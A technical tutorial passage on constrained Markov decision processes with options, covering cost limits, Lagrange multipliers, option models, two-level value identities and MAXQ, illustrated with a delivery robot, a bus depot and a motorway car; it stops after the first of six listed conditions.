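# Constrained Markov decision processes with options: splitting a safety-limited control problem into high-level and low-level policies

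## Constrained decision processes and options: the background

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models a step-by-step task in which a controller should earn as much reward as it can while keeping expected harm under a fixed limit. An option is an action that lasts many steps, such as crossing a room or charging a battery. In a CMDP with options, a high-level policy chooses among options, and a low-level policy picks the action at each step while an option runs. CMDPs come from operations research and options from artificial intelligence, and much of the theory of each developed separately.

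### States, actions and values

A delivery robot in an office building, for example, must keep clear of people. At every time step the robot is in some state $s$, which records its position, its battery charge, the parcel it carries and the people nearby. It takes an action $a$, such as a wheel speed and a steering angle. The next state is uncertain because wheels slip and people change direction, so the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the chance of each possible next state $s'$. Each step also yields a numerical reward $r$, perhaps +10 for a delivered parcel and a small deduction for every step on the way. An episode is one complete run, here a delivery round.

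"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Whether this holds depends on what the state records as well as on the system being modelled. In a model of people moving through a building, for example, if the state records a person's position but not the direction they are walking, their earlier positions still help predict the next one, so the model is not Markov.

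A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total future reward the policy can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s_0 = s, \pi \,\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the state that follows. This recursion, the Bellman equation, lets a method compute values from single steps. A planner computes them using known transition probabilities. Reinforcement learning, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents as a family of methods for sequential decisions, usually has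 to estimate them from experience of the environment.

### Adding a cost limit

Nothing so far protects the people in the corridor. One could subtract a penalty from the reward for every near miss, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in earlier work that penalised flat bus batteries, where too large a penalty distorts learning and too small a one allows violations.

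A CMDP keeps harm in a separate account. Each step carries a cost $c \ge 0$ beside its reward, for instance 1 whenever the robot is within half a metre of a person and 0 otherwise. The designer then sets a cost limit $d$, and the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

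In the standard reference, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999), a single controller minimises one cost, such as delay, subject to inequality constraints on other costs. Maximising a reward is the same as minimising its negative, so the formula above is equivalent to Altman's problem.

The unit of $d$ depends on how the cost is totalled. Some work discounts the cost, as the formula does, and some adds it up over an episode without discounting. A robot that incurs a cost of 1 on each of 1,000 steps has an undiscounted total of 1,000, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ its discounted total is just under 100. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) mixes the two conventions in its experiments, training the learners' value estimates on discounted totals but using undiscounted ones for evaluation.

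More important for safety, the limit applies to the average cost over episodes. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit. They found the same pattern with constrained policy optimization, a well-known safe learning algorithm. On a simulated navigation task with the same limit, its mean cost was 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

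*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) compares the expected-cost limit with two other kinds of requirement. A pointwise constraint is stronger than an expected-cost limit because it must hold at every step. A chance constraint requires the whole run to stay in safe states with at least a stated probability. For the robot, a pointwise constraint would be "never come within half a metre of anyone", and a chance constraint would be "complete 99 rounds in 100 without doing so". A very small $d$ brings the expected-cost limit closer to these requirements. If costs come in whole units and are not discounted, a limit of 0.01 means that at most one episode in a hundred can contain any cost, since each such episode adds at least 1 to the total being averaged. With a limit of 25, every episode could contain some cost.

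### The multiplier as a price

The usual way to handle the limit is to put a price on cost. The price is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and it turns the constrained problem into

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

Suppose a shortcut through the canteen saves the robot time worth 2 units of reward and adds one expected unit of cost. The shortcut is worth taking at $\lambda = 1$ but not at $\lambda = 3$. A training algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the measured cost is above $d$ and lowers it, to no less than zero, while the cost is below $d$. The designer sets the limit $d$, which has a real-world meaning, and the algorithm searches for the penalty $\lambda$.

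Whether a suitable price exists is a mathematical question with a fairly reassuring answer. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, developed the multiplier approach for total expected cost, which includes discounted cost as a special case. The usual requirement is Slater's condition: at least one policy must keep its expected cost strictly below $d$. Under that condition, as *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the standard CMDP has no duality gap, so the priced problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. The delivery robot meets the condition easily, because it can stay on its charger all day. (The best policy under a limit may still have to choose between actions at random, as *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* allows for.)

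These results concern exact solutions. Tetteh and Fleming point out that when neural networks replace exact values, the multiplier steers the optimisation but does not guarantee that even the average cost stays within the limit. On the navigation task above, three algorithms with learned multipliers finished training at mean costs between 47 and 55, about twice the limit. The multiplier also responds only to the mean, so it does not distinguish between two policies with equal mean cost, even if one concentrates all its harm in a few terrible episodes.

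### Options

The robot's steering command may change ten times a second, while its decision to take the lift and not the stairs stands for minutes. Options are a way to write both into one model. In the definition of Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, an option $\omega$ has three parts:

- an initiation set $I_\omega$, the states in which the option may start;
- an option policy $\pi_\omega$, the rule that picks the action at each step while the option runs;
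- a termination condition $\beta_\omega(s)$, the probability that the option stops on reaching state $s$.

In their example of a robot docking with its battery charger, the docking option may start only where the charger is in sight, so its policy need not cover the rest of the building. The option stops with probability 1 once the robot has docked or if the charger drops out of view. An ordinary action also counts as an option, one that always stops after a single step, so a controller can choose from a single set that includes both "cross the lobby" and "turn left slightly".

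Some useful options need to keep track of what has happened since they began. An option that stops after thirty seconds cannot rely on $\beta_\omega(s)$ alone unless the state includes a clock. Sutton and colleagues allow for this with semi-Markov options, whose behaviour may depend on everything since the option began. An option that stops when it has used up its budget, its share of the cost limit, must also be semi-Markov unless the state records how much of the budget it has used.

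The standard way to execute options is call-and-return. A policy over options $\mu$ selects an option $\omega$ that can start in the current state. The option's policy $\pi_\omega$ then selects actions until the option stops, which happens with probability $\beta_\omega(s)$ in each new state $s$ the environment reaches. Then $\mu$ selects another option.

This affects safety. If a child runs into the lobby while the robot is halfway across, $\mu$ cannot choose a new option until the current one ends. The robot can respond only if $\pi_\omega$ makes it swerve or brake, or if $\beta_\omega$ ends the option. Sutton and colleagues also study a looser scheme that interrupts an option early when switching is expected to yield more reward, but a designer has to add it.

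### Decisions at irregular times

$\mu$ makes decisions at unequal intervals. Crossing the lobby might take 20 steps when it is empty and 60 when it is full, and $\mu$ makes no decision during the crossing. A decision problem whose actions take varying and possibly random amounts of time is a semi-Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state-action pair, an expected reward and a joint distribution over where the action ends and how long it takes.

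Sutton and colleagues prove that an ordinary Markov decision process together with any fixed set of options, each run until it stops, is a semi-Markov decision process. The proof is short. Once the starting state and the option are fixed, the odds of every later event up to the option's end follow from the transition probabilities, $\pi_\omega$ and $\beta_\omega$, and nothing before the start matters. For an option that lasts $k$ steps, the Bellman equation becomes

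$$V^{\mu}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^{k} V^{\mu}(s_k) \mid s_0 = s, \mu \,\right],$$

where $k$ is itself random. The factor $\gamma^k$ does the timekeeping. At $\gamma = 0.99$, whatever follows the lobby counts for 82% after a quick crossing and 55% after a slow one. A planner that has an option model, the expected reward, cost and end state of running an option, can use this equation without simulating the individual steps.

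The theorem requires the options to be fixed and each option to run to its end. If training keeps changing $\pi_\omega$, the consequences of choosing an option keep changing while $\mu$ is learning them. Some later work relaxes the second condition. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) treats both the semi-Markov version, where the high-level policy chooses only when the previous option has stopped, and a version that models the high level as an ordinary Markov decision process.

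The theorem covers rewards but not a cost limit. Costs add up over time just as rewards do, so they can be tracked in the same way. The limit is harder to handle because $d$ applies to the whole episode, while each option covers only part of it. An option that seems safe on its own may use up allowance that a later option needs.

### Why combine them

Options are appealing partly because they can speed up planning. Sutton and colleagues planned routes through a small grid of four rooms. With single-step moves, correct values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per round of computation. With ready-made options for walking to a doorway, they spread by one room per round, and two rounds were enough for a complete optimal plan. The goal in that test was itself a doorway. When the experimenters moved it to the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could not solve the task, and the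 planner needed the single steps as well. Options do not raise the best achievable reward, since a policy made of single actions can ultimately do just as well.

Flat policies, which pick every action directly and use no options, seem to struggle most with long tasks under a cost limit. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk round a C-shaped maze in at most 500 steps, with a cost of 1 for every step too close to a wall and a limit of 25. Six flat safe learners reached the goal in between 0 and 38% of trials. Three of the six met the limit but never reached the goal, mostly because the robot stood still. Their two-level method succeeded in 88% of trials at a mean cost of about 15. The hierarchy is not its only difference from the flat learners, because it also learns a model of its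 surroundings and uses it to check movements for safety. Its high level also sets target positions instead of choosing among options.

Other tasks naturally have two time scales. Qi and colleagues schedule charging at a bus depot with more electric buses than chargers. The choice of which buses to plug in can stand for a while, but the charging power changes at every time step with the electricity price and solar output. They make the allocation of chargers the option and the charging power the low-level action, and the cost measures how far batteries fall below a minimum level. Any departure or arrival ends the current option, because it changes which buses can charge.

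Dividing control into options does not by itself make a controller safe. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone with an option to serve a busy area of a mobile network. Choosing that option may be sensible, but the drone can still collide with something or run out of battery during the flight. Splitting a CMDP this way therefore raises three questions. The first is what the split requires for the two levels together to still solve the original problem. The second is whether the controller stays within the safety limit when that limit covers the whole episode and each level controls only part of what happens. The third is whether the split reduces the training data needed, or whether the gains come from other things the designers added along with the hierarchy.

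## Writing a safety-limited problem as two levels

To split a CMDP into two levels, a designer must first decide which choices should last for multiple time steps. In Qi and colleagues' model of a bus depot, the option is the allocation of chargers, and the per-step action is the charging power. The reward includes a deduction each time a waiting bus gives up its charger, which discourages needless swaps.

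### Start sets and stopping rules

An option at the depot is a list of the buses that get a charger. The smaller test has six buses present and three chargers, which gives 42 possible lists. With 20 buses and ten chargers, there are 616,666. That is too many to write a separate option policy for each, so the low-level policy takes the list as an input.

The start set allows any option to start when at least one bus is at the depot, and a separate rule restricts the choice to buses that are there. The stopping rule $\beta_\omega$ is learned during training, except that an arrival or departure always ends the option. To detect arrivals and departures, the controller must know which buses were at the depot one step earlier, so the state must include this as well as the battery levels, recent prices and time of day.

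Hand-written options take more care. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2025) defines six such options for a simulated car on a three-lane motorway. In the table, a target is a speed and a position on the road, and it counts as safe if whichever car is behind could still brake in time.

| Option | May start when | Stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | always | one step has passed |
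| Hold speed and position | the present speed and position are safe | one step has passed |
| Speed up; slow down | the target is safe | the car is within 0.01 m/s of the target speed, or the target is no longer safe |
| Change lane left; right | the car is at least 5 cm from the new lane's centre, is moving at 3 m/s or more, and the target is safe | the car is within 5 cm of the centre, drops below 3 m/s, or the target is no longer safe |

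Emergency braking can start anywhere, so the car always has an option available. The minimum speed is needed because a crawling car might never finish its lane change. That would violate the usual mathematical assumption, also made in *The Termination Critic* (2019), that every option eventually ends. The targets must also stay fixed while an option runs. If the target for "speed up" were always 2 m/s above the current speed, it would rise as the car accelerated, so the target is the next multiple of 2 m/s instead.

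The car repeats the safety test at every step, so a manoeuvre that becomes dangerous halfway through ends there. But the test relies on a crude prediction in which the car reaches its target instantly and nothing else changes. The test is a hard rule rather than a cost limit. A designer could use both, with the cost signal counting unsafe behaviour that the rule allows.

### Placing the cost and choosing the horizon

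The cost belongs on every step of the original process, whichever option is running. At the depot it is

$$c_t = \sum_m \max\big(0,\; 0.2\,E_{\text{bat}} - E_{m,t}\big),$$

where $E_{m,t}$ is the energy in bus $m$'s battery and $E_{\text{bat}}$ is the battery's capacity. Each bus adds however many kilowatt-hours it is short of a 20% charge. Steps last ten minutes, so a bus that stays 5 kWh short for an hour adds 30 to the total.

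The high level needs a cost value that includes the cost accrued after an option ends as well as while it runs. The depot's power limits prevent the controller from draining a connected battery below 20%, so new shortfalls arise on the road. A bus's departure ends the current option, so if the bus leaves with too little charge, the shortfall appears under a later option, not the one whose allocation caused it.

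Qi and colleagues add up reward and cost over one day, without discounting. Over a full day of 144 steps, a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ would make a shortfall in the last step count only 24% as much as the same shortfall in the first, which is hard to justify when either could strand a bus. An undiscounted total suits a task with a natural end, provided the state includes the time, because a half-empty battery matters more at eight in the morning than at eleven at night. A task with no natural end needs a discount or an average per step.

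### Fixed options: the option model

If the options are already built and will not change, the high level needs only an option model. For an option $\omega$ that starts in state $s$ and lasts $k$ steps, the model has three parts:

$$R(s,\omega) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k \mid s_0 = s, \omega \,\right],$$

$$C(s,\omega) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, c_1 + \gamma c_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} c_k \mid s_0 = s, \omega \,\right],$$

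$$P_\gamma(s' \mid s,\omega) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Pr(\text{the option stops after } k \text{ steps, in } s' \mid s_0 = s, \omega).$$

*Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models* (2012) gives the formulas for reward and end state. The cost formula is the reward formula with $c$ in place of $r$.

For example, the delivery robot has an option to cross the lobby, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a deduction of 0.1 per step. Half the time the lobby is empty, and the robot reaches the lift in 20 steps. The other half of the time the lobby is full, and the robot takes 60 steps, has one near miss on the 30th, and ends up at the stairs. $R$ is about −3.17. $C$ is 0.37 rather than 0.5 because the near miss is discounted by the time it happens. The discounted end-state weights are 0.41 for the lift and 0.27 for the stairs.

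Those weights add up to 0.68, not 1. *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models* explains the gap by treating discounting as a chance of $1-\gamma$ at each step that the process ends. The missing 0.32 is then the probability that the process ends before the robot gets across. Without discounting, the weights would sum to 1, as they do in the version that *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) uses for tasks that run indefinitely.

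A designer who knows the transition probabilities does not have to simulate whole crossings to get these numbers. As long as the option's behaviour depends only on the current state, the model satisfies a recursion like the Bellman equation, as *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) notes. For cost it is

$$C(s,\omega) = \sum_a \pi_\omega(a \mid s)\Big[\, c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(1-\beta_\omega(s')\big)\, C(s',\omega) \Big].$$

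The factor $1-\beta_\omega(s')$ stops the count when the option ends.

Some planners, such as the one in *Learning Abstract World Model for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (2024), simplify further by using an expected-length model, which treats an option's duration as unrelated to where it ends. In the lobby example, the two are closely related. If the planner discounts both endings by the average duration of 40 steps, the lift and the stairs each get a weight of 0.33, and its estimate of any cost at the lift is 18% too low.

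Even the exact model, like the cost limit, uses only averages. An option that incurs a cost of 1 in 50% of its runs has the same undiscounted $C$ as one that incurs a cost of 50 in 1% of its runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) also starts from a given set of options but learns the probability that each will run safely. If any cost counts as unsafe, that probability is 50% for the first option and 99% for the second. This distinguishes the two options but doesn't account for how severe the rare failure is.

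Fixed options can be learned instead of written by hand. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) groups states into blocks and learns each option by solving a separate, small CMDP. Its constraints govern where the option ends up rather than harm. They make the option behave as the high-level model predicts, so a plan made with the model still works when the robot carries it out.

### Learned options: two processes that share one clock

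An option model is out of date as soon as training changes the option. For options that are still being learned, *DAC* (Double Actor-Critic; Zhang and Whiteson, 2019) rewrites the problem as two ordinary Markov decision processes that both advance one step whenever the environment does.

The high level now makes a choice at every step, even if the choice is usually to carry on. Its policy combines the stopping rule with the policy over options:

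$$\pi_H(\omega_t \mid s_t, \omega_{t-1}) = \big(1-\beta_{\omega_{t-1}}(s_t)\big)\,\mathbb{1}[\omega_t = \omega_{t-1}] + \beta_{\omega_{t-1}}(s_t)\,\mu(\omega_t \mid s_t).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. When an option stops, $\mu$ may pick the same one again. Since the policy depends on the previous option, that option has to be part of the high-level state. On the first step there is no previous option, so $\mu$ chooses one.

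Zhang and Whiteson had only a reward. Qi and colleagues added a cost to both processes. For a cost that may depend on the action, the full construction is:

| | High-level process | Low-level process |
|---|---|---|
| State | $(\omega_{t-1}, s_t)$ | $(s_t, \omega_t)$ |
| Action | $\omega_t$ | $a_t$ |
| Policy | $\pi_H(\omega_t \mid s_t, \omega_{t-1})$ | $\pi_L(a_t \mid s_t, \omega_t) = \pi_{\omega_t}(a_t \mid s_t)$ |
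| Transition | $\sum_a \pi_{\omega_t}(a \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a)$ | $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\;\pi_H(\omega_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}, \omega_t)$ |
| Reward | $\sum_a \pi_{\omega_t}(a \mid s_t)\,r(s_t, a)$ | $r(s_t, a_t)$ |
| Cost | $\sum_a \pi_{\omega_t}(a \mid s_t)\,c(s_t, a)$ | $c(s_t, a_t)$ |

Zhang and Whiteson prove that every run of the original problem corresponds to exactly one run of each process, with the same probability and the same total reward. Improving the policy in either process therefore improves it in the original. The argument works for any per-step signal, so it covers cost too. Both processes have the same expected total cost $J_C$, and both carry the whole limit $d$. This does not allow twice the harm, because the two levels are counting the same cost. (The values of individual states at the two levels are also linked, by identities that come with conditions of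 their own.)

The table also shows that the low-level policy $\pi_\omega$ appears in the high level's transitions, reward and cost, and that $\pi_H$ appears in the low level's transitions. When one level learns, the other level's problem therefore changes. Zhang and Whiteson say that in theory the two levels should take turns, each training on fresh data while the other stays fixed, but in practice they train both levels on the same data to make better use of each sample.

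At the depot, the high-level state already includes the previous allocation, which is needed to calculate the deduction for unplugging, so nothing has to be added. The cost depends only on battery levels, so it is the same at both levels without averaging over actions. The high-level transitions still depend on the low-level policy. If that policy learns to charge at half power, buses leave with less energy under the same allocation.

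This affects the safety limit as well as the reward. Early in training, the charging policy may be so poor that no allocation keeps the expected cost below $d$. The high-level problem then has no safe solution, even though the full depot problem has one. Slater's condition, which requires some policy to stay strictly below the limit, has to hold for each level given the other level's current policy.

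The two levels must also count reward and cost consistently. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* points out that a two-level problem reduces to Zhang and Whiteson's pair only if the low-level reward depends only on state and action, and the high-level reward is its one-step average. A bonus for finishing an option violates these conditions, as does an extra safety penalty that only the low level receives. With such a penalty, the low level's total safety cost is no longer $J_C$, so comparing it with $d$ does not show whether the original limit holds.

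### Fixed or variable length

An option can last a set number of steps or stop in response to events. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed lengths, partly because learned stopping rules can degenerate. For example, options may shrink to single steps, or one option may run for the whole episode, and either outcome makes the hierarchy useless. Fixed lengths also simplify the arithmetic, because if every option lasts $k$ steps, the discount between high-level decisions is always $\gamma^k$ and the option model doesn't have to account for duration.

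Another way to keep options from shrinking is to leave their length variable and penalize switching, as *When Waiting is not an Option* does with its deliberation cost. The depot's deduction for unplugging a bus has much the same effect. The penalty belongs in the reward, because if it were part of the safety cost, switching options would use up some of $d$ even when no harm occurred.

A fixed option length is a problem for safety because events can require a new decision before the option ends. If each allocation at the depot lasted an hour and a bus left after 20 minutes, its charger would sit unused for the remaining 40, perhaps while another bus waited with a low battery. On the motorway, no single length works because a full lane change takes about five seconds, but emergency braking must be open to review at every step. A reasonable compromise is to set a maximum length, tracked by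 a clock in the state, and list the events that end the option early.

Wibault and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using fixed lengths only in training. Once trained, their high-level policy picks a new option at every step. They also rescale the reward of a $k$-step option so that it counts the same as a single action, which helps when training the two levels together. Rescaling a safety cost this way would be risky. With $k = 25$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a near miss on every one of 25 steps would count as 1 instead of about 22, and the designer would have to undo the rescaling before comparing the total with $d$.

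### When one level is enough

Many problems mix a discrete choice with a continuous one without needing options. *Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions* (2015) cites a description of the discrete part as the "what" and the continuous part as the "how". A flat policy can choose both together if the "what" can reasonably change at every step, though the paper notes that choosing the "how" could be treated as a subtask.

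Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *CHPO*, define a constrained version of this problem and an algorithm for it, constrained hybrid-action policy optimization. The policy for such a problem, as Yan (2026), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces*, writes it, is

$$\pi(m, a \mid s) = \pi(m \mid s)\;\pi(a \mid s, m),$$

where $m$ is the discrete mode and $a$ is the continuous action.

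The bus problem fits this form exactly. Its state already includes the previous allocation, so $\pi_H$ times $\pi_L$ is a flat policy that picks an allocation and a charging power every ten minutes. The options add a stopping probability, which makes "keep the present allocation" easy to represent and perhaps easier to learn. A flat policy also has a reason to leave the buses where they are, because unplugging them incurs the same deduction. Qi and colleagues expect the two-level version to explore better and converge faster, which is a claim about training, not about what each version can express.

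Flat algorithms differ widely in how well they meet a cost limit. Zhou and colleagues report a proof that CHPO converges to the best policy while satisfying the constraints. Yan retested it on four simulated tasks with three cost limits each, training for 320,000 steps. In one task, the policy parks a car by choosing a direction (left, straight or right) and a distance. CHPO met the limit in 2 of the 12 settings, and Yan's own method, H-CVPO, met it in 10. A simpler flat method with a Lagrange multiplier met it in 9, but always earned less reward than H-CVPO.

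On the parking task, CHPO finished with a mean cost of about 92 under all three limits, the highest of which was 2. Yan attributes the identical results to CHPO minimising cost whenever its cost estimate is over the limit and maximising reward otherwise. With an estimate far above 2, all three limits lead to the same updates. The retest used only three random seeds per setting, and none of the methods used options, so it does not show whether splitting the problem into two levels would have helped.

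A flat policy can also commit to several steps at once by outputting a sequence of actions. Wibault and colleagues describe this approach, called action chunking, as a one-level alternative to their method. It is simple, but a robot cannot react to anything that happens during the sequence, whereas an option policy sees the new state at every step.

Options are easier to justify when good controllers for the longer manoeuvres already exist. De Cooman and Suykens argue this for driving, where cruise control and lane assist could serve as options and the car would only have to learn when to use them.

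## The value identities and the conditions they need

Training either level requires an estimate of future reward and cost. The high-level estimate starts just before an option is chosen, and the low-level estimate starts just after. A short derivation relates the two, so a designer can train both levels from the same value estimates.

### From the option value to the high-level value

Let $V_L^R(s,\omega)$ be the option value: the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards when option $\omega$ is active. It includes everything up to the end of the episode, not only what happens while $\omega$ runs. The option policy picks an action, the action yields a reward, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$:

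$$V_L^R(s,\omega) = \sum_a \pi_\omega(a \mid s)\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; U^R(\omega, s') \Big].$$

The term $U^R(\omega,s')$ is the value on arrival, meaning the expected reward from $s'$ before it is settled whether $\omega$ stops there. If $\omega$ continues, the value is $V_L^R(s',\omega)$. If it stops, $\mu$ picks a new option:

$$U^R(\omega,s') = \big(1-\beta_\omega(s')\big)\,V_L^R(s',\omega) + \beta_\omega(s') \sum_{\omega'} \mu(\omega' \mid s')\,V_L^R(s',\omega').$$

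Now collect the terms for each option $\omega'$. Its coefficient is $\beta_\omega(s')\,\mu(\omega' \mid s')$, plus $1-\beta_\omega(s')$ if $\omega'$ is the option already running. That is exactly the high-level policy $\pi_H(\omega' \mid s',\omega)$. The pair $(\omega,s')$ is also a state of the high-level process, whose next decision is whether to keep $\omega$, so the value on arrival is the high-level value:

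$$V_H^R(\omega,s') = U^R(\omega,s') = \sum_{\omega'} \pi_H(\omega' \mid s',\omega)\,V_L^R(s',\omega').$$

This is Proposition 2 of Zhang and Whiteson. (One line of their printed proof omits the weights $\mu$ and has $s$ where $s'$ belongs, but the definitions earlier in their paper give the result above.)

Suppose the delivery robot is halfway across the lobby. Its crossing option stops here with probability 0.25. If it stops, $\mu$ picks "cross" with probability 0.6 and "wait" with probability 0.4. The high-level policy therefore gives "cross" a probability of $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.9$ and "wait" a probability of 0.1. If the option values are 6 for "cross" and 4 for "wait", the high-level value is $0.9 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 4 = 5.8$.

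The derivation uses only two facts about $r$: it is a number attached to each step, and the numbers add up. Cost has both properties. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) obtains cost values for an ordinary CMDP in the same way, by replacing the reward with the cost. With options, the replacement gives

$$V_L^C(s,\omega) = \sum_a \pi_\omega(a \mid s)\Big[\, c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; V_H^C(\omega,s') \Big],$$

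$$V_H^C(\omega,s') = \sum_{\omega'} \pi_H(\omega' \mid s',\omega)\,V_L^C(s',\omega').$$

If the robot's expected future cost is 0.5 when it crosses and 0.1 when it waits, the high-level cost value is $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.46$. The two options would have different cost values even if the per-step cost depended only on the state, because they lead to different later states.

### Why one critic per signal is enough

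Both Zhang and Whiteson's main method and the bus scheduler train their policies with advantages. An advantage is the difference between the value of a particular choice and the average value under the current policy. Once the high level has chosen $\omega$, the previous option no longer affects what follows, so the value of that choice is $V_L(s,\omega)$. The high-level cost advantage is therefore

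$$A_H^C(\omega) = V_L^C(s,\omega) - \sum_{\omega'} \pi_H(\omega' \mid s,\omega_{\text{prev}})\,V_L^C(s,\omega').$$

In the lobby, the high-level cost advantage is $+0.04$ for crossing and $-0.36$ for waiting. At the low level, the cost advantage of an action is its immediate cost plus the discounted value on arrival, minus $V_L^C(s,\omega)$. Both formulas use only the option values and the probabilities in $\pi_H$, which the controller already has. One reward critic and one cost critic, each taking the state and the active option as inputs, can therefore serve both levels.

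The reverse does not work. A high-level critic that outputs 0.46 gives no way to recover the 0.5 and the 0.1.

The average takes little computation when there are few options. Zhang and Whiteson used four options and a network with one output for each. The critic would have to evaluate up to 42 charger allocations at the smaller bus depot, which is still easy, but up to 616,666 at the larger one. There, a designer would probably estimate the average from a sample of allocations drawn from $\mu$. The term for keeping the present allocation needs only one evaluation. The sampled part has weight $\beta$, which is small where options rarely stop, so sampling error matters little there.

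The value on arrival also lets a learner update its estimates at every step instead of waiting for the option to end. A 60-step crossing then gives 60 updates rather than one.

### MAXQ: splitting a value along time

The identity above averages over options. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, splits a value into what happens during a subtask and what happens after it. In MAXQ, a task consists of subtasks that call smaller subtasks, down to single actions. When a parent task $i$ calls subtask $j$ in state $s$, the value is

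$$Q(i,s,j) = V(j,s) + F(i,s,j).$$

Here $V(j,s)$ is the expected reward while $j$ runs, and the completion function $F(i,s,j)$ is the expected discounted reward from the end of $j$ to the end of $i$. (Dietterich writes $C$ for $F$, but $C$ is the cost here.) The same rule applies to $V(j,s)$, so the total is a sum of one term for each level.

Dietterich's example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. It earns 20 for delivering a passenger and loses 1 for every action. The taxi is one square south of the passenger, whose destination is seven moves from the pick-up point. The value of this state is

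$$-1 + 0 - 1 + 12 = 10.$$

Moving north gives a reward of −1 and completes the navigation subtask, so that subtask adds no further reward. Picking up the passenger gives another −1. The delivery contributes 12, which is the reward of 20 minus 1 for each of the eight remaining actions.

With only two levels, the same split expresses the option value in terms of the option model:

$$V_L^C(s,\omega) = C(s,\omega) + \sum_{s'} P_\gamma(s' \mid s,\omega) \sum_{\omega'} \mu(\omega' \mid s')\,V_L^C(s',\omega').$$

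For the robot at the start of the lobby, the crossing had an expected cost of 0.37, and the discounted end-state weights were 0.41 for the lift and 0.27 for the stairs. If the expected cost from then on is 0.2 at the lift and 0.5 at the stairs, the option value is about 0.59, and more than a third of it comes from after the crossing. Separating the two parts helps with diagnosis because an option that is harmful while it runs needs a different fix from one that leaves the robot in a bad place. At the bus depot, where shortfalls occur on the road, much of the harm from a poor allocation would appear in the completion term.

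These identities give the value of any policies the controller has. Dietterich distinguishes two standards of optimality for those policies. A hierarchically optimal policy achieves the highest total reward possible within the given hierarchy. A recursively optimal policy solves each subtask as well as possible given the policies of the subtasks below it, without regard to what happens after that subtask ends.

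A small maze shows the difference between recursive and hierarchical optimality. A robot in the left of two rooms must reach a goal in the right room, and every move gives a reward of −1. The subtask "leave the room" rewards leaving by either door equally, so the robot learns to use the nearer one. But the goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower, so from some squares the nearer door leads to a longer route. If the designer gives the subtask final rewards of −2 and −6 for the two doors, the recursively optimal policy also becomes hierarchically optimal. In a larger problem, the designer would have to guess these numbers. An algorithm can correct the guesses by solving the whole hierarchy repeatedly, but Dietterich notes that this is not always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

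Under recursive optimality, a subtask ignores its context and so can be reused, as when the taxi uses the same navigation policy to fetch and to deliver. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes two ways to get the better door choice. One is to add a third part to the value, the reward expected after the parent task ends, which achieves hierarchical optimality. The other, used in MAXQ, is for a programmer to make the relevant information, such as the destination, an input to the subtask.

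Recursive optimality is weak for safety because each option can minimise its own cost and still produce a harmful route. Suppose one door can be reached without near misses but opens onto a crowded corridor with an expected cost of 2, while another has an expected cost of 0.5 but opens onto an empty corridor that adds no cost. An option trained only on its own cost picks the first door and quadruples the total. The low-level process of Zhang and Whiteson avoids this mistake in principle because its value includes what happens after the option ends. Training can still settle on a policy that no small change improves but that is not the best one.

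### Six conditions

**Cost must add up over steps.** Suppose the constraint limits the largest single-step cost in an episode. If that cost is 3 during an option and 2 afterward, the correct value is 3, but the recursion above would give 5.

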